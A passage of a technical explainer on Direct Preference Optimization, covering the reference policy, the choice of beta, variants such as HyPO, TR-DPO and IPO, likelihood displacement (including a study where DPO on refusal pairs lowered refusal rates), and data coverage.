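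Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it moves the parameters in the direction of $\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$, which combines raising the log-probability of the chosen response with lowering that of the rejected one. The weight, which lies between 0 and 1, is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response would be preferred.

In the gradient of the DPO loss, the reference policy appears only in the weight on each pair. For a single pair, a different reference would change the length of the step but not its direction. A batch adds up the directions of many pairs in proportion to their weights, so the reference can still change the direction of the combined step. As with a reward model's scores, a step can widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses while both fall.

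Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without the weight can make the language model degenerate. That version's loss is $-\Delta_\theta$, which has no minimum. It weights a pair equally however wide the gap becomes, and training can keep lowering the loss by making the rejected response ever less likely. This result supports using a weight that shrinks as the gap widens. Any sigmoid loss provides one, even a loss on the policy gap alone, and the reference only shifts where the shrinking begins.

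### A worked pair

Suppose that the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −45. The reference gap is −5, which means that the reference makes the rejected response about 148 times as likely. Let $\beta$ be 0.1. As training raises the policy gap, the DPO loss and the same loss without the reference take these values:

| Policy gap | DPO loss | DPO weight | Loss without reference | Weight without reference |
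|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (start) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| −2 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.798 | 0.550 |
| 0 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

When the policy gap reaches −2, the chosen response has an implicit reward 0.3 higher than the rejected one, so the implicit rewards rank the pair correctly. But the policy is still about 7.4 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. The chatbot generates answers for users from the policy's probabilities, without using the reference.

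The reference raises the loss when it already favors the chosen response. If the two log-probabilities were swapped, the reference gap would be 5. DPO would again start at 0.693, while the loss without the reference would start at 0.474. If the policy gap then fell from 5 to 2, perhaps through training on other pairs, the DPO loss would rise to 0.854 and the weight to 0.574, even though the policy still made the chosen response 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. The loss without the reference would be only 0.598. DPO therefore pushes harder than the loss without the reference to preserve an advantage that the reference already gave to the chosen response.

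### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, argue that the handicap does harm on pairs like the one in the table. They call a pair pessimistic if its reference gap is negative. On such a pair, the DPO weight drops below one half as soon as the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still makes the rejected response more likely, which they call "premature satisfaction". In their example, $\beta$ is 1, the reference gap is −3 and the policy gap is −1, so the DPO weight is 0.12. Without the reference, it would be 0.73.

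The researchers measured how common pessimistic pairs are by computing reference gaps on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B. The first was only pretrained, the second also had supervised fine-tuning, and the third was trained further with SimPO, a preference loss that uses no reference policy. The share of pessimistic pairs fell with more training but was still about 45 per cent for the third version.

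A gap can be negative because the chosen response is longer, not because the model is wrong about quality. These gaps aren't corrected for length, and longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. If tokens average a log-probability of −1, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200 have a gap of −100. So some of the pessimistic pairs are probably just pairs in which the labeler preferred the longer answer.

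The researchers' remedy, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces the reference gap with zero whenever it is negative:

$$-\log \sigma\big( \beta (\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}\}) \big)$$

HyPO's loss for the pair in the table is the loss without the reference, which starts at 0.974, and for the swapped pair it is the ordinary DPO loss. HyPO keeps the reference term when it raises the margin the policy must reach for a given loss, and drops it when it lowers that margin.

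Yuan and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback with each loss, using the same settings, including $\beta = 0.01$. They measured quality on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a preview version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. The agreement rate is the share of held-out pairs for which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

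| | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 24.3% | 28.8% |
| Raw win rate | 21.9% | 28.5% |

HyPO's answers also beat DPO's in 55.9 per cent of direct comparisons, and HyPO took about as long to train. A simpler remedy, adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses to DPO, raised the length-controlled win rate to only 26.1 per cent and the agreement rate to only 56.3 per cent, even at the best of the five strengths tested.

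The win rates are better evidence than the agreement rate, which is a weak guide to the answers the policy would write itself. At $\beta = 0.01$, the change raises the starting weight of a pair with a reference gap of −5 only from 0.500 to 0.512, but it raises that of a pair with a gap of −100 to 0.731. Most of the added pressure must therefore have come from pairs with very negative gaps, which are likely to be those with much longer chosen responses. Those pairs may explain the gain in win rates. The raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled one, which suggests that HyPO's answers were longer too.

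The paper's main result is larger, an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO across two benchmarks and four starting models. But this version of HyPO also uses a model already trained with SimPO as its reference and subtracts a constant margin of 10 from the gap difference. For the Llama-3-8B base model, the full version had a length-controlled win rate of 34.7 per cent, 10.4 points above DPO. In the direct comparison, removing negative reference gaps accounted for only 4.5 of those points.

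The full version scored higher than DPO on the average of six tests of general ability for three of the four starting models. But it scored lower on grade-school mathematics for three of the four, including five points lower for the Llama-3-8B base model.

HyPO also has a theoretical drawback, because it loses DPO's link to the KL-penalised objective. Suppose labelers are evenly split between responses A and B, and the reference policy favours B with a gap of 5. The labels favour neither response, so DPO leaves the gap at 5, while the loss without a reference shrinks it to 0. HyPO uses a reference gap of 0 when A is the chosen response and 5 when B is, so its loss is lowest at a policy gap of 2.5 in B's favour.

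Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk. If a label is wrong and the reference ranks the pair correctly, the reference gap is negative, so HyPO puts more weight on the wrong label than DPO would.

### The effect of beta

In DPO, $\beta$ converts an improvement in the gap into a difference in implicit rewards, and so determines how far the gap has to move before the weight becomes small. The last column of this table shows how far the gap would eventually rise above the reference gap if labelers picked the chosen response three times in four and the policy could fit each pair exactly:

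| $\beta$ | Rise that lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.313 | Weight after a rise of 10 | Eventual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.475 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.269 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.007 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00005 | 1.1 |

The policy gap eventually rises above the reference gap by $\ln 3 / \beta$, because the implicit rewards must differ by $\ln 3$ to predict a three-in-four preference. In the worked pair, whose reference gap is −5, the policy gap would settle at about 6 with $\beta = 0.1$, but at −2.8 with $\beta = 0.5$. For any $\beta$ above 0.22, the best policy would still make the rejected response more likely. If all labelers agreed, no finite gap would minimise the loss, and $\beta$ would determine only how quickly the pressure to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows.

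The gradient also has a factor of $\beta$ in front, but with common optimisers this factor has little effect on training speed. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant hardly changes the steps.

Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, and they tried values from 0.05 to 5 in an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews. They did little tuning of $\beta$ for summarisation and say their results may therefore understate what DPO can do. Yuan and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.1 for their own DPO runs. They describe $\beta$ as the inverse of the KL coefficient, whereas in the original derivation it is the coefficient itself. Both papers put $\beta$ in the same place in the loss, so a smaller value lets the policy move further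 from the reference policy.

The best value of $\beta$ has to be found by experiment. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which lowering $\beta$ generally improved performance, up to a point. When $\beta$ was too low, the model gave drastically different probabilities to a small set of tokens and its output deteriorated badly. This fits the table, where a $\beta$ of 0.01 keeps nearly full pressure on a pair whose gap has already risen by 10.

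Some researchers adjust $\beta$ during training. A method called β-DPO sets it for each batch according to the difference in implicit rewards, $M$:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[ 1 + \alpha (M - M_0) \big] \beta_0$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the starting value, $M_0$ is a baseline for the difference and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $M_0 = 0.3$, a batch with an average difference of 1.3 gets a $\beta$ of 0.15. The higher $\beta$ makes training ease off sooner on pairs the policy already separates well. The method also filters out outliers. ε-DPO instead adjusts $\beta$ separately for each pair, by checking whether the log-probability ratio moves steadily in one direction when $\beta$ changes slightly. Both methods rest on the idea that a single value of $\beta$ penalises some pairs too much and others too little.

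### Which model to use as the reference

The reference policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model that the trained policy starts from. In the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, this model also generates the responses that labelers compare, so the training pairs consist of text that the policy is likely to produce.

Public datasets often contain response pairs written by a model other than the one being trained. The loss is still easy to compute, since it needs only the log-probabilities of the two responses. But if the policy would almost never write such responses, training mostly adjusts probabilities that have little effect on its output.

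Rafailov and colleagues faced this problem with Anthropic's dialogue dataset, whose responses came from an unidentified large language model. They first trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, to predict the chosen responses, and used the result as both the reference and the starting policy. For the Reddit summaries, they accepted a smaller mismatch, since the labelers had compared summaries from a different but similarly trained fine-tuned model.

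This preliminary training also changes the reference gaps. Suppose it raises the chosen response's log-probability from −50 to −40 and, because the two responses share a subject and style, also raises the rejected one's from −45 to −39. The reference gap shrinks from −5 to −1. DPO still starts at a loss of 0.693, but the policy now starts closer to ranking the pair correctly.

The reference can also be a different model from the starting policy. If the policy gap starts at −5 and the reference gap is −20, the pair starts with a loss of 0.20 and a weight of 0.18, as though training had already widened the policy's gap. If the reference gap is 5, the pair starts with a loss of 1.31 and a weight of 0.73. A reference that already ranks the pairs well therefore raises the gap the policy needs for a low loss, and puts more weight on pairs where the policy's gap is smaller than the reference's.

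Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of a better reference by replacing the SimPO-trained reference in the full version of HyPO with the ordinary fine-tuned model. The length-controlled win rate fell from 34.7 to 29.3 per cent for the Llama-3-8B base model and from 49.5 to 45.3 per cent for the instruction-tuned one. Using the better reference requires training it first.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise cite evidence that a strong, well-aligned reference can improve DPO considerably. In the study they cite, ordinary DPO also consistently beat two reference-free variants, though later reference-free losses have done better.

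### Updating the reference during training

As training continues, the policy may move further from a fixed reference. Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO) instead updates the reference during training. Hard updates replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals, while soft updates move the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's.

A hard update makes the reference gap equal to the policy gap again. In the worked pair, an update when the policy gap has reached −2 raises the loss from 0.554 to 0.693 and the weight from 0.426 to 0.5, their values at the start of training. This also addresses premature satisfaction, but unlike HyPO, it removes the protection for pairs that the original reference ranked correctly.

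Liu, Fang and colleagues describe the updates as a way to prevent the policy from diverging too far, which is true only of its distance from the latest reference. If each round of training reached its optimum on choices that follow the same reward $r$, it would multiply every response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalising. After $K$ rounds the policy would be proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{K r(x, y)/\beta}$$

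with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the original reference. Three complete rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would therefore lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta \approx 0.033$. In practice, training stops well short of the optimum, so each round starts from a model closer to the current policy.

Other methods combine updates to the reference with a particular order of training. sDPO divides the preference data into chunks and uses the model trained on one chunk as the reference for the next. Curri-DPO does something similar but orders the pairs from easy to hard, starting with those whose responses have very different ratings.

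Yuan and colleagues included TR-DPO in their comparison, along with RainbowPO, which mixes the usual reference with an idealised one that has the same gap for every pair. These are the length-controlled win rates, in per cent:

| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | RainbowPO | HyPO, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 22.6 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 38.9 |
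| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

TR-DPO beat ordinary DPO in all four cases, by 1.4 to 7.5 points. On the Llama-3-8B base model, it also beat the version of HyPO without its two additions, which scored 28.8. The developers of a competing method reported these figures and say they tuned each method they reproduced with a small search. RainbowPO also corrects for response length, so its results don't isolate the effect of mixing references.

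### Combining several references

Some researchers have tried to give the policy the strengths of several models by using all of them as references. Le and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. Multi-DPO, or MDPO, computes a separate DPO loss for each reference and takes a weighted average. Multi-Reference Preference Optimization, or MRPO, first combines the references into one:

$$\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^k(y \mid x)} \right)^{-1}$$

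where the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. This is a weighted harmonic mean, which lies close to the smallest of its inputs. If two equally weighted references give a response log-probabilities of −50 and −80, the combined value is −79.3. A single reference that finds a response very unlikely can therefore all but cancel out the others.

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) tested both methods with the original weights and with several new schemes, such as weighting each reference by how accurately it ranks held-out pairs. The policy was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the seven references ranged from that same model to one with 14 billion parameters. The training data were 5,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF. All the losses divided each response's log-ratio by its length.

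On SafeRLHF, DPO with a single reference beat every combination for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, one combination did better on average than the single references, though the error bars leave the difference uncertain. The original weighting failed on UltraFeedback because the gradients stopped being valid numbers within the first few batches. The paper's abstract reports that six of the seven single references consistently beat all the combinations, but it doesn't mention the combination that did better on average on UltraFeedback.

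Wu and Echarghaoui found that the choice of single reference made little difference. They conclude that the reference mainly checks grammatical coherence and that most of the training signal comes from the preference pairs. They compare it to ridge regression, which pulls every coefficient towards zero even though nobody believes zero is the right answer. However, their test was small and measured only how often the policy gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. It didn't measure the quality of the text the policy writes, which Yuan and colleagues found improved with a better reference.

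One possible reason Wu and Echarghaoui give for the poor results is that several KL terms may pull the gradient in contradictory directions. For a single pair, they can't. With several references, the MDPO gradient is

$$-\beta \left[ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \, \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\text{ref}}^k - \Delta_\theta)\big) \right] \nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$$

so every reference pushes the policy gap in the same direction, and they differ only in how hard they push. Dividing by response length changes the direction itself, but in the same way for every reference. If two equally weighted references have gaps of −5 and 5 while the policy gap is −5, their weights at $\beta = 0.1$ are 0.5 and 0.73, and the pair gets the average, 0.62. A single reference with a gap of about −0.3 would have the same effect on that step.

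## How far the DPO policy can still move from its reference

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective averages the policy's log-ratio to the reference over every response the policy might write. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in each recorded pair. The two approaches share an optimum when the comparisons are unlimited and cover every response, but on a finite dataset, a policy can have a low DPO loss and still be very far from its reference.

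### The same loss with both probabilities falling

In the previous section's worked pair, the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −45, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Very different changes to the policy lower the loss by the same amount:

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Implicit rewards | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −50 | −45 | 0 and 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −40 | −55 | 1 and −1 | 0.127 |
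| Only rejected falls | −50 | −65 | 0 and −2 | 0.127 |
| Both fall | −60 | −75 | −1 and −3 | 0.127 |

In the last row, the chosen response has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely, but the loss is as low as in the second row, where that response became 22,000 times more likely. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, DPO keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near the reference's ratio but doesn't keep either probability near its reference value.

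*Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen response's probability. The logarithm also favours this route because it changes more when a probability falls than when it rises by the same amount. Cutting a probability from 0.04 to 0.03 changes its logarithm by 0.29, while raising it from 0.04 to 0.05 changes it by only 0.22.

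The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses do not always both fall. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six Llama models on UltraFeedback and compared the scores before and after each gradient step. The chosen response's score sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and so did the rejected one's. They prove a guarantee only for the gap between the two scores. If a model is already at a minimum of its loss, adding one more comparison with a very small weight will not shrink the gap for that pair.

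Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the DPO loss also follows from a much weaker penalty than the KL divergence. Suppose the penalty covers only the set $S_x$ of responses recorded for a prompt:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta \sum_{y \in S_x} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

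At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. A little more probability on an unrecorded response adds its reward, while on a recorded one it adds $r - \beta(\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + 1)$. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest reward among the unrecorded responses, and suppose no recorded response beats it. Setting the two amounts equal gives

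$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x, y) - r_{\max}}{\beta} - 1$$

for each recorded response. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus terms that are the same for both responses, which cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula and leave the DPO loss. But at this optimum every recorded response has at most $1/e$, or 37 per cent, of its reference probability. The supposition is mild, since a prompt usually has only two recorded responses. The result doesn't prove that training ends at this optimum, only that the DPO loss can't tell it apart from the optimum of the RLHF objective.

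### Where the lost probability goes

A response with a log-probability of −50 has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so losing that probability hardly matters. But the training step that lowers it also changes the probabilities of other responses, because the same parameters determine them all. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a response missing from the data provides no preference signal, so no label corrects the policy if that response becomes too likely.

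This spillover can be useful. In an example adapted from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), a prompt has three equally likely responses, A, B and C, and B's features lie halfway between A's and C's. Labelers compare only A and B, and prefer B 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO puts B's implicit reward one point above A's. The shared features put C's reward one point above B's, and the policy becomes (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). The chosen response, B, has become less likely, but if C really is that good, this policy is the optimum of the RLHF objective. Because labelers never compared C with anything, the DPO loss would be the same if C were terrible.

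Song and colleagues tested both situations in simulations. With 100 responses described by 16 features, and comparisons covering only the first 50, DPO and RLHF both lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses but raised that of the best response, which wasn't in the data. With 500 responses that shared no features, and comparisons covering half of them, DPO made the other half more likely on average, although the comparisons gave no information about their quality.

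### Likelihood displacement in language models

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training lowers the loss. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Razin and colleagues found displacement in a setting that avoids most of the causes earlier researchers had proposed: limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets and the initial supervised fine-tuning. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to use a single token to say whether it agreed. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different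 prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
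| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to the same word capitalized differently or with a space in front, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Results were similar for models without supervised fine-tuning.

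A language model scores each token by multiplying its internal state by that token's weights, then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the weights are $(2, 0)$ for "No", $(3, 1)$ for "Never" and $(-2, 0)$ for "Yes", and the state is $(1, -2)$. The scores are 2, 1 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. To prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the state in the direction of the first token's weights minus the second's, which is $(-1, -1)$. Adding this vector to the state gives $(0, -3)$, and the scores become 0, −3 and 0. "No" is now 20 times as likely as "Never", up from 2.7 times, but its own probability has fallen to 0.49. "Yes" has also risen to 0.49, because the step lowered the state's first coordinate, for which "No" and "Never" have positive weights and "Yes" has a negative one.

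The score of "No" fell by 2, which is the product of its weights with those of "Never", 6, minus their product with themselves, 4. Razin and colleagues derive a similar measure for longer responses, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

Here $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. To test the measure, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more when the scores were higher, and rose when the scores were lowest. The edit distance between the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, barely predicted these changes.

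### Models that refused less after training on refusals

Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can undo safety training. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench test set and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each. Refusals counted as better than non-refusals, and a reward model picked the winner when both responses were of the same kind. Although DPO training on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

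In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", this pushed the models away from what the two responses had in common, which here was refusing. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rates.

Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented it, but training on the filtered data raised refusal rates more. However, the filter removes nearly all the data, and keeping more than 15 per cent brought the problem back. Training on a separate set of responses labeled by people caused no displacement.

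Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has often improved general chat models, so displacement may often be benign. Harm is more likely in mathematics, because few responses to a problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several papers that found DPO tends to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning.

### Changing the loss to prevent displacement

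Pipano and colleagues look for a penalty that doesn't favour falling probabilities. The KL penalty on a single response, seen as a function of the ratio $t = \pi / \pi_{\text{ref}}$, is lowest at $t = 1/e$. They replace it with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where the policy matches the reference. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with a different score for each response:

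$$\beta \, \frac{\log t}{t} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \beta \log t$$

SquaredPO's score drops steeply as a response becomes less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the chosen response keeps its probability, the score gap reaches 2 once the rejected response has fallen to about a ninth of its reference probability. Under DPO, the rejected response must become about 500 million times less likely to produce the same gap. SquaredPO's score also peaks at $t = e$, so the loss doesn't reward making the chosen response more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference. Pipano and colleagues used SquaredPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with four passes through the data. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive benchmark results.

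*ACPO* (2026) constrains the chosen and rejected responses differently, in models that take both images and text. With ordinary DPO, the chosen responses' implicit reward rose, then fell to about 2, while the rejected responses' fell to about −25. ACPO kept the chosen reward higher, with a slightly wider gap between the two. But a reward of 2 is above the starting value of 0, so even with DPO the chosen responses ended up more likely than under the reference, which is not displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

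Lambert names two more remedies, Cal-DPO and AlphaPO, and writes that the exact practical effect of displacement is not well known.

### When one response always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies another way the policy can move far from its reference. If one response wins every comparison with another, no finite score gap minimises the pairwise loss, so DPO drives the losing response's probability towards zero. This happens for any $\beta$, however strongly the developer meant to keep the policy close to its reference.

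In a small sample, a response often wins every comparison. Even if only 80 per cent of labelers prefer it, it wins three out of three about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated this with three responses, where A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. DPO moved all the probability to A at every value of $\beta$ they tried.

A separate reward model has the same problem in principle, but they argue that in practice developers regularise reward models, which then underfit the data. If the reward model stops with a reward gap of 4 between two responses, the KL-penalised objective raises the gap between their log-probabilities by $4/\beta$ relative to the reference policy, so doubling $\beta$ halves the movement.

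But DPO would reach the same policy gap if training stopped when the implicit rewards were 4 apart. The argument therefore depends on reward models underfitting more than DPO policies do, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues don't test on language models.

### IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds that the policy's response beats a response from the data, minus the KL penalty. The log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a winning probability from 0.98 to 0.99 adds more to them (0.70) than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 (0.41). Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the winning probability itself, which can't exceed 1. On recorded pairs this leads to a squared loss:

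$$\Big( \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \Big)^2$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ are the policy gap and the reference gap. Instead of always pushing the policy gap up, IPO has a target for it, and pushes it back down if it overshoots. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5 above the reference gap. If labelers disagree, some pairs pull towards 5 and others towards −5, and the gap settles in between. The table shows how far the policy gap eventually rises above the reference gap, if labelers compare only these two responses and the policy can fit them exactly:

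| Share of labelers who prefer the chosen response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 1.00 | no limit | 5.0 |

The two columns put $\beta$ on different scales, so the important difference is how their values grow. In the simulation with three responses, the IPO policy stayed near the reference when $\beta$ was large.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's fixed target lets it reach zero loss with the pair still in the wrong order. If the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is −8 under the reference, the policy's target gap at $\beta = 0.1$ is −3, where the rejected response is still 20 times as likely as the chosen one.

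IPO doesn't prevent displacement either. In the worked pair, it would penalise the move to −60 and −75, because the gap rises by 20 instead of the target of 5. But its loss is zero if both responses end at −60, where the chosen one is again 22,000 times less likely than at the start. Razin and colleagues found displacement with both DPO and IPO.

### Coverage of the data

Song and colleagues study how much of the response space the data must cover before either method can guarantee a good policy. They assume that the comparisons use responses from the reference policy, and that both methods learn rewards that are accurate on average for such responses. DPO's guarantee then requires global coverage, a limit on how many times more likely any policy could make a response than the reference does. This limit is 1 divided by the smallest probability the reference gives any response. If the reference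 gives a 200-token response a probability of $6 \times 10^{-61}$, the limit is more than $10^{60}$, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful unless responses share features that the data cover.

To show that DPO can fail without this coverage, they use a reference that produces only responses A and B and never C. Suppose DPO sets the implicit rewards of A and B both 0.01 too low. Their difference is still right, so the loss doesn't change. But at $\beta = 0.1$, both probabilities are then $e^{-0.1}$ times what they should be, and the missing 9.5 per cent of the probability goes to C. Since the reference gives C a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite. A real language model gives no response a probability of exactly zero, but if C had a reference log-probability of −100, it would still add about 9.3 to the divergence.

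RLHF rules this out because it computes the penalty on responses that the policy itself writes. If the policy started producing C, C would turn up in the samples and incur the penalty. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, which developers often enforce by clipping them. The best policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference, which has no KL penalty, so its penalty can't exceed the reward it gains:

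$$\beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le 2R$$

The divergence is therefore at most $2R/\beta$, so RLHF needs coverage only for policies within that distance of the reference. This may still be a weak guarantee, because the limit is 100 when $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Song and colleagues also note that a policy with a modest KL divergence can make individual responses exponentially more likely than the reference does.

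### Sampling from the policy during training

Song and colleagues' remedy is to add the missing penalty to DPO. At each step, the software computes the DPO loss on recorded pairs, then has the policy write new responses and uses them to estimate the KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The new responses need no labels and no reward model, but generating them takes time. The method is called hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO, and is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name. The researchers tested it on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, using GPT-4 to judge the results:

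| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These are averages over three runs. The penalty cut the divergence by 40 per cent for the smaller model and 29 per cent for the larger one, and the summaries improved. After five passes through the data instead of one, the larger model also drifted less with the hybrid method than with DPO.

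With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid method lowered it only to 8.09. The hybrid method also had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, at 30.7 per cent against DPO's 28.4. In summarisation, however, it had a lower win rate than PPO. Song and colleagues say this may mean their theory doesn't explain every advantage of online RLHF, and suggest that separate reward models may generalise better.

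Online DPO labels the new responses too, which would also correct the policy's preferences among them. Lambert describes a related method, D2PO, which uses a reward model to label new pairs during training.

### What limits the drift in practice

The runs with extra passes show that the KL distance in DPO depends on how long training continues as well as on $\beta$. Lambert writes that $\beta$ explicitly sets this distance, which is true of the exact optimum when the data cover every response. Training choices therefore have to help keep the policy close to the reference, which is the purpose of the KL penalty.

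One of these is the learning rate. Lambert recalls that DPO took some months to catch on after its release in May 2023, while people worked out the right data and settings, including "surprisingly low learning rates". With small steps and few passes over the data, training ends long before the gaps approach infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also mention early stopping as a way to limit overfitting in DPO.

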